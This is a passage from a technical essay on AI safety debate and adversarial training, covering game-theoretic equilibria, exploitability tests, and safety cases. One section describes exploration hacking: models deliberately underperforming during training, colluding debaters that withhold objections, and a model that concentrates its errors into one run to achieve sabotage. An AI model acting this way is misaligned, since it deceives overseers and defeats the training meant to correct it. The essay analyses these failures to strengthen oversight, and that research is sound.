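Over the nine rounds, later defenders given a modest amount of search usually beat all the earlier attackers, and later attackers usually beat earlier defenders, so the two sides did not simply cycle through the same strategies. Tseng and colleagues found it easy to defend against any fixed attack, but the defence did not carry over to slightly different rings. The vision transformer was vulnerable too, so the weakness is not explained by the use of convolutional networks, which process a board in small patches. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play. A program that only plays copies of itself may never see positions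 that would expose a mistake they all share.

### Image generation

Generative adversarial networks (GANs), which train an image generator against a discriminator, can make good images without reaching a Nash equilibrium. *A Closer Look at the Optimization Landscapes of Generative Adversarial Networks* (Berard, Gidel and colleagues, 2019) measured the curvature of each player's loss after training. The generator made excellent images even though it tended to end at a saddle point of its loss, where some small change to its weights would have improved its score against the current discriminator.

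In image generation, an equilibrium requires that the generator cannot gain by changing while the discriminator stays frozen, which developers do not need. The generator's expected payoff is an average over the images it produces, so unless the discriminator scores all images equally, the generator can gain by producing only the highest-scoring image, which would make it useless. An equilibrium in the weights may not even exist. Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis point out that one does exist when the generator can match the real data exactly, but real generators usually cannot.

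Developers can ignore all this because they judge a GAN by its images. A common measure, the Fréchet inception distance, compares statistics of generated and real images, and lower is better. In *Training Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data*, Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2020) lowered the record on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, from 5.59 to 2.42. They found that one kind of divergence came from a lack of data, which let the discriminator memorise the real images until its feedback to the generator became meaningless. They stabilised training by randomly altering the images shown to the discriminator, without changing the loss functions or the networks. Without that diagnosis, the divergence could have been mistaken for a problem with min-max optimisation.

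Diffusion models, which train one network on a fixed loss, have since largely replaced GANs. That fits the view that adversarial training is troublesome, although diffusion models also have other advantages.

### Robust classification

An attacker can often make an image classifier fail by changing each pixel too slightly for people to notice. Adversarial training includes such an attacker:

$$\min_w\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,c)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}L(w;x+\delta,c)\Big].$$

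Here $x$ is an image, $c$ is its correct class, $L$ is the loss of a classifier with weights $w$, and the attacker may change each colour value by at most $\varepsilon$. The attacker computes a new perturbation $\delta$ for every image in a few gradient steps, rather than training a second network over many images, so the classifier always trains against something close to a best response.

Researchers measure success by accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks. On CIFAR-10 with $\varepsilon=8/255$, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) reached 74 per cent in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, about three points above the previous record. A stronger attack could only lower that figure. The best ordinary classifiers classify nearly all of the unaltered images correctly.

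Some of the remaining gap exists because some altered images no longer show the original object. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that people would also level off at around 90 per cent for this reason. Much of the rest seems to come from poor generalisation. In *Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2020), Rice, Wong and Kolter found that with continued training, classifiers kept improving under attack on their training images but got worse on new ones. If the min-max problem itself were the obstacle, the classifiers should also have struggled on the training images.

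### Which of these features debate shares

The cases differ most in how exactly a program can score the game and how easily it can find a best response.

| System | Size | Source of the score | Best responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit hold'em | $10^{14}$ decision points | Exact rules | Exact |
| Five hidden-information games | 6 to 27 million information states | Exact rules | Exact, in under two minutes |
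| Go | Comparable to no-limit hold'em | Exact rules | Trained attackers |
| GANs | All images | A learned discriminator | Trained generators or discriminators |
| Robust classifiers | Small changes to each image | Known labels | A few gradient steps |
| Prover-verifier games | All written solutions | An answer key, in current experiments | Trained provers |
| Debate | All transcripts | A judge who may be wrong | Trained debaters |

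Measured exploitability is low only in the first two rows, where a program can compute exact best responses, and even there mainly with full tables. Debate and prover-verifier games are too large to compute exact best responses. They are closest to Go, where the only practical test is to train an attacker. But Go has advantages over debate. The winner of a finished Go game is certain, while a debater can also win by exploiting the judge. A Go player also has at most a few hundred legal moves, while a debater can write almost anything.

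Prover-verifier games with an answer key have an advantage, because the key gives an exact score during training. The experiment by Kirchner and colleagues also resembles the nine rounds in Go, and their later verifiers withstood newly trained attackers. The Go results are a reason for caution about that success. KataGo's defence never lost to the original adversary, but a retrained version of that adversary beat it in 92 per cent of games, using 8 per cent as much computing power as the defence.

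Debate training shares the regularisation that helped in the hidden-information games. The usual Kullback-Leibler penalty on language models has the same form as the middle term of magnetic mirror descent, with the original model as the reference $\rho$. This is a reason to expect less cycling than the simplest theory predicts. But developers would have to find the right penalty strength for each game, since a strong penalty also shifts the equilibrium.

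GANs are the most hopeful comparison, since their developers get good results without reaching equilibrium. Debate might likewise produce correct answers even when both debaters could still improve. But GAN developers can compare their images with real photographs, and no such check exists for the questions debate is meant to answer.

### Whether practical failure points to hardness

Most of these failures are no more likely if the games are hard than if they are not, so they do little to support Bernasconi and Castiglioni's explanation. Coarse models of the game explain the poker programs' failures, weak regularisation may explain the earlier results with policy gradients, and a shortage of data explains much of the trouble with classifiers and some of the trouble with GANs. All three problems also occur in games that have efficient algorithms.

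The successes are equally weak evidence against hardness. CFR solves limit hold'em because the whole game fits in a table, and the PPAD-hardness proofs do not cover two-player games of that kind.

Go is the hardest case to dismiss because the failures persisted despite more data, nine rounds of training and a new architecture. Lichtenstein and Sipser proved in 1980 that deciding who wins at Go is PSPACE-hard on boards of arbitrary size. But the positions that defeat KataGo take little computation to play correctly, since amateurs quickly learn to recognise a threatened ring and save it. Worst-case hardness did not prevent self-play from producing superhuman programs, and it gave no indication of where they would fail. Poor exploration explains the pattern better, although nobody has confirmed this by finding a training method that removes the weakness.

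This is only partly reassuring for oversight training. A reviewer trained only against copies of its own coder could miss a bug that any junior programmer would catch, even if the code-review game is computationally easy. Developers would then need more varied opponents, which they could look for without first settling whether the game is PPAD-hard.

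## Checking whether an equilibrium has been reached

Training could reach an honest equilibrium without anyone being able to tell. This would be a problem for a safety case, which needs evidence for its first claim, that training has reached an approximate global equilibrium. A global equilibrium can be hard to check even after training has found it, whereas a first-order equilibrium is easy to check even when it is infeasible to find.

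### What gradients can confirm

To check the first-order conditions, a developer computes the gradient and considers each weight separately. The best small change moves a weight towards the top of its permitted range if the gradient favours a higher value, and towards the bottom otherwise. Adding up the gains from these changes gives the largest first-order improvement available. The calculation takes little more compute than one training step. But in the prover-critic game, two players could pass this check while almost all of their possible improvement remained.

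A stricter check would ask whether any small change helps, including changes that the gradient does not reveal. Suppose a player wants to minimise

$$f(x_1,x_2)=x_1^2+x_2^2-4x_1x_2$$

and neither weight can go below zero. At the origin the gradient is zero, and raising either weight alone makes $f$ larger. Raising both by $t$ changes $f$ by $-2t^2$, so the origin is not a local minimum. With $d$ weights, the helpful change could involve any of about $2^d$ combinations.

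Murty and Kabadi used functions of this kind in 1987 to prove that checking whether a given point is a local minimum is NP-hard. Halving every weight divides $f$ by four, so if any permitted point makes $f$ negative, there are such points arbitrarily close to the origin. *Complexity Aspects of Fundamental Questions in Polynomial Optimization* (2020) explains that the origin is therefore a local minimum exactly when no permitted point makes $f$ negative, which is NP-hard to decide. Minimization is the special case of a min-max problem in which the opponent has no influence, so checking a local equilibrium is at least as hard as checking a local minimum.

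This leaves open whether a developer could aim for some other point that is easy to verify. *On the complexity of finding a local minimizer of a quadratic function* (2020) rules this out in general for quadratic functions on regions with flat sides, by showing that no efficient algorithm can find a local minimum unless P equals NP. However, *Complexity aspects of local minima and related notions* (2020) gives an efficient check for cubic polynomials without constraints. Ordinary linear algebra can also confirm a local minimum if the gradient is zero and the function curves upwards in every direction. Large networks usually fail this test because their weights can be changed in many ways without changing the outputs.

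These proofs concern exact local minima, but a developer checking for a local equilibrium only needs to know that no nearby strategy is noticeably better. The greater difficulty is that a safety case requires a global equilibrium, and a debater's best strategy may be far from its current one.

### Why a trained opponent gives only a lower bound

When a developer freezes one player and trains an opponent against it, the result is only an estimate of exploitability. If $\hat y$ is the response found against $x$, and $\hat x$ the response found against $y$, then

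$$\mathcal{E}(x,y)\ge f(x,\hat y)-f(\hat x,y).$$

The true best responses would do at least as well as the trained ones, so the measurement may be too low but can't be too high. One successful attack proves that the players are not at equilibrium, but a failed attack may mean only that the attacker was weak.

*Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) measured how much exploitability a trained opponent can miss. The researchers tested an opponent that combined reinforcement learning with search on simple poker strategies whose exploitability they could calculate exactly. They compared it with Lisý and Bowling's poker-specific attacker. The figures are in big blinds per game.

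| Strategy under attack | True exploitability | Trained opponent | Poker-specific attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always folds | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Always calls | 2.33 | 1.61 | 2.31 |
| Plays at random | 8.80 | 8.71 | 5.69 |

The trained opponent missed 31 per cent of the weakness of a player who always calls, even though that weakness is obvious. The other attacker missed 35 per cent of the weakness of a random player. Taking the better result in each row gives at least 98.9 per cent of the true value, so it makes sense to use several attackers built in different ways. In debate, though, nobody could tell how much the best attacker had missed, because the true value would be unknown.

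An opponent trained to exploit a particular player is a better test of that player's weaknesses than a generally strong opponent. In a small poker game called Leduc, a nearly optimal program won 0.72 chips per game from a trained network, while opponents trained against that network won an average of 2.23. A debater could likewise do well against a more capable model and still have a serious weakness that neither has found.

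Timbers and colleagues also suggest recording how much training an attacker needs. A strong chess program that loses to one clever line of play is as exploitable as one that always resigns, but much harder to beat. In Go, attackers kept finding weaknesses in programs that had already withstood earlier attacks, so the amount of training needed would be more informative than a simple pass.

### The tests proposed for debate

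Buhl and colleagues propose several methods for showing that debaters are not passing up large rewards. They call such evidence an exploration guarantee and wrote in 2025 that they did not know how to obtain a robust one. UK AISI lists several of these methods among its open empirical problems.

The test that comes closest to measuring exploitability is to freeze the prover and keep training the estimator. In a zero-sum game the prover's loss is the estimator's gain, so this test mainly measures what the estimator had left to learn. If the prover's reward does not fall much, Buhl and colleagues would count this as evidence that the prover was not holding back. That seems slightly off, because checking this would also require freezing the estimator and training the prover.

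Another test uses best-of-$n$ sampling, in which a model makes $n$ attempts and the developer keeps the one with the highest reward. If a trusted model's best attempts score clearly higher than the trained debater, the debater is missing a better strategy. This method can only find strategies that the trusted model already tries occasionally. If one attempt in a thousand contains a winning objection, a thousand attempts have a 63 per cent chance of including one, but the chance falls to 0.1 per cent if only one attempt in a million does. When rewards are noisy, the highest-scoring attempt may just be lucky, so the developer should score it again in new debates.

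A developer could also train a separate model to predict how much reward further exploration would bring. Its predictions might draw on evidence that a short search would not provide, such as how progress slowed in earlier training runs. But training it requires examples where the remaining reward is known, and these will mostly come from smaller models or easier questions. The predictions may therefore be least reliable for the most capable debater, for which the developer most needs them.

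Two other proposals examine the model's internals, so they do not depend on an attacker finding the missing strategy. One would use an account of the network's computation to predict whether training stopped because it reached an equilibrium or because it failed to explore. The other would estimate how the model would respond to small changes in its training data, then look for data that would have an unusually large effect on its reward. Buhl and colleagues strongly expect that exploration guarantees will need new techniques of this kind.

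### Models that hold back

All the tests are harder to trust if a model is deliberately keeping its reward low. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) define the term by two conditions: the model almost never produces the behaviour the developer wants to reinforce, yet a similar prompt or a small change to the weights would bring it out. The second condition distinguishes holding back from inability.

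They describe three patterns. A model might avoid high rewards entirely, producing a flat reward curve like that of a failed training run. It might improve for a while and then plateau below its real ability. Or it might earn high rewards in a way that preserves some behaviour it prefers.

The tests cannot detect the last pattern because it leaves no missing reward. This may matter less in debate than it seems. If every strategy with near-maximal reward gives honest answers, a model that earns such a reward must be mostly honest during training, whatever its motives. Buhl and colleagues consider this an advantage of their approach, since they need to rule out missing reward but not to define or detect scheming. The model might still behave differently after training ends.

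The other two patterns threaten the frozen-opponent test most directly. A model that held back before can do so again when the developer trains it further, and the flat result will look like an equilibrium. The two debaters might also hold back together. *A conceptual framework for exploration hacking* describes a coalition of misaligned debaters that avoids raising valid objections to dangerous claims. Neither debater would then teach the other to make those objections, and further training of either one might change nothing.

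Building the attacker from a different, trusted model removes the incentive to hold back, and so does best-of-$n$ sampling from such a model. But the trusted model will often be weaker and may not be able to find what the debater is hiding. A predictor of exploration could also fail if its training examples contained only honest failures. In principle, tests of the model's internals depend least on its cooperation.

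Buhl and colleagues also propose experiments on models deliberately trained to hold back. Jang and colleagues ran such experiments, though not on debate. They trained models with 14 billion weights to underperform on certain tasks. Some of these models then resisted reinforcement learning meant to restore their performance, but simple countermeasures still worked. Other models monitoring their outputs could distinguish them from models that lacked the ability. Adding moderate random noise to their weights improved their performance, although larger amounts destroyed it. Training them to imitate good solutions restored the missing ability within about 100 steps.

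Imitation is harder to use in debate, because nobody has a collection of winning objections to arguments that people cannot check. A developer could plant known bugs in code and train the reviewer on the correct objections, but the reviewer might still withhold objections to other bugs. More encouragingly for debate, Jang and colleagues found that tasks with graded rewards were harder to resist than multiple-choice questions, and prover-estimator debate has graded rewards.

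They also audited leading models that had not been trained to hold back. When a prompt told the models only that they were in training, exploration hacking was rare. Some models underperformed badly when the prompt also explained the consequences and suggested a strategy. In another experiment, twelve models had to discover facts about their training from files. A judge model classified 18 per cent of trials as exploration hacking when the files contained the least information, and 23 per cent when they contained the most. These rates are not negligible, but occasional underperformance is unlikely to defeat training, because training can still reward and reinforce the remaining attempts. The audit appeared in April 2026, so it does not cover later models.

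### Reading success from the prover's payoff

Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest a much simpler test for prover-estimator debate. They write that "one can read off whether training has succeeded" from the prover's expected payoff. They conclude that if this payoff is high enough, the prover answers correctly on more than a $1-5\epsilon$ fraction of questions.

The soundness theorem does not support this by itself. It promises that for every prover there is some estimator that holds a dishonest prover's payoff down, but training may have produced a different estimator. Let $v$ be the prover's measured payoff, and let $s$ be the most by which a better estimator could lower it. The theorem then limits the fraction of wrong answers, $\gamma$, to

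$$\gamma\le 1-\rho^{k+1}(v-s-\eta).$$

With $\rho=4$ and $k=3$, an honest prover can secure a payoff of 1/256, or about 0.0039. If $v$ equals that payoff, $\epsilon$ is 0.01 and $s$ is zero, at most 1 per cent of answers are wrong. Each increase of 0.001 in $s$ raises that limit by about 26 percentage points. Once $s$ reaches 0.0039, the theorem no longer guarantees anything.

A prover that answers every question wrongly can pass the test. Suppose the estimator is right about every answer, so the prover gains nothing from the opening draw. In each round the prover labels the estimator's probability about right, which also gains it nothing, and chooses a true subclaim. The estimator gives the last subclaim a probability of 99.6 per cent. The prover labels this too low, the human judge confirms the subclaim, and the prover gains 0.004. Its payoff is now slightly higher than an honest prover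 is guaranteed, even though the estimator was only 0.4 percentage points off. If the estimator had given 50 per cent, the prover would have gained 0.5.

No prover can earn more than $1/256+\eta$ against an estimator that responds as well as possible, so if a prover earns more, the estimator needs more training. Completeness guarantees an honest prover a minimum payoff against any estimator. If the prover's average is lower than that, either it is not playing the honest strategy or its arguments do not meet the theorem's conditions.

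The best reply is that Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe training that has converged to a Stackelberg equilibrium, where the estimator by definition responds almost as well as possible. $s$ is then tiny, and the payoff does show whether the prover is honest. They advise updating the estimator several times per prover update to keep $s$ small throughout training. A developer could go further by freezing the final prover and training several new estimators against it before measuring the payoff.

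This is a good procedure. If the payoff is high and the estimator is close to its best response, the inequality guarantees honesty, so the developer doesn't have to check whether the prover could improve. But the developer still has to show that $s$ is small, and training new estimators gives only a lower bound on it, so the payoff test still depends on the best-response problem.

The measurement also has to be precise. Distinguishing a prover that is right 95 per cent of the time from one that is always right requires detecting a difference of about 0.0002. If payoffs from single debates have a standard deviation of 0.5, detecting it takes about 26 million debates. Payoffs should vary much less near an honest equilibrium, and a standard deviation of 0.05 would reduce the number to about 260,000.

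The later protocol by Li and colleagues is easier to check because the challenger follows an explicit procedure, so there is no trained challenger whose quality is in doubt. With $\rho=4$ and three levels, one run catches a false answer with probability at least 1/64. A claimant that was wrong on 5 per cent of questions would lose at least one debate in 1,280 on average. If it lost none of about 3,800 debates on random questions, a developer could be 95 per cent confident that its error rate was below 5 per cent. This test assumes that the judge never wrongly accepts a final claim, but it does not require evidence that training has reached an equilibrium.

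### How much certainty safety needs

A safety case does not require perfect honesty. Buhl and colleagues allow a small error rate and choose a setting in which a few errors cannot do much harm. Their research agent works in an offline data centre for perhaps 12 hours, then sends back a paper, and the developers reset the data centre.

The permitted shortfall grows only in proportion to the error rate we tolerate. In the example with $\rho=4$ and three levels, accepting wrong answers on 20 per cent of questions instead of 5 per cent raises it from 0.00004 to 0.00016. A more stable argument or a shallower debate would raise it far more.

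Continued training helps with errors that appear when the questions change. Let $D$ be the most damage that one decision can do, $m$ the number of decisions between updates, $T$ the total number of decisions, and $\epsilon'$ the error rate that remains at equilibrium. Leaving out a constant factor, Buhl and colleagues suggest a bound on the average damage per decision of

$$D\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt T}+\epsilon'\right).$$

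If $m$ is 100, the first term is $0.1D$ after a million decisions and $0.01D$ after a hundred million. The second term never shrinks, so this approach is acceptable only if $D$ is small. The approach also assumes that the updates work, and a model that holds back could prevent them from working.

Models with the same average error rate can pose very different risks. Suppose an agent takes 100 actions in each of 20 runs and errs on 1 per cent of them, or about 20 errors in total, and that sabotage requires five errors in the same run. If the errors fall at random, the chance that at least one run has five or more is about 7 per cent. A model that can choose when to err could put all 20 into one run and keep the same average. UK AISI makes this point about learning theory, which usually treats failures as random, while the worst case for safety is a model that controls them strategically.

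Buhl and colleagues assume that every error is as harmful as possible, and argue that the agent still could not make enough errors in a single run to cause a disaster. But the equilibrium theorem limits errors only on average over many runs, while their argument needs a limit for each run.

They would also debate each finished paper several times and use it only if it passed every time. If each debate had an independent 50 per cent chance of catching a false paper, ten debates would let through about one false paper in a thousand. But debates between copies of the same models are not independent, and a flaw the checker cannot recognise would pass all ten.

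Where a single action could do serious harm, Buhl and colleagues hope to apply debate to proposed actions before the system carries them out. They also think a proven limit on errors would be some evidence that the model is not badly misaligned in general. Neither idea gives a guarantee about a particular action, because the limit applies only to the average error. Even at an exact equilibrium, the theorem for prover-estimator debate allows wrong answers on up to 3 per cent of questions when $\epsilon$ is 0.01, and it does not limit which questions those are.
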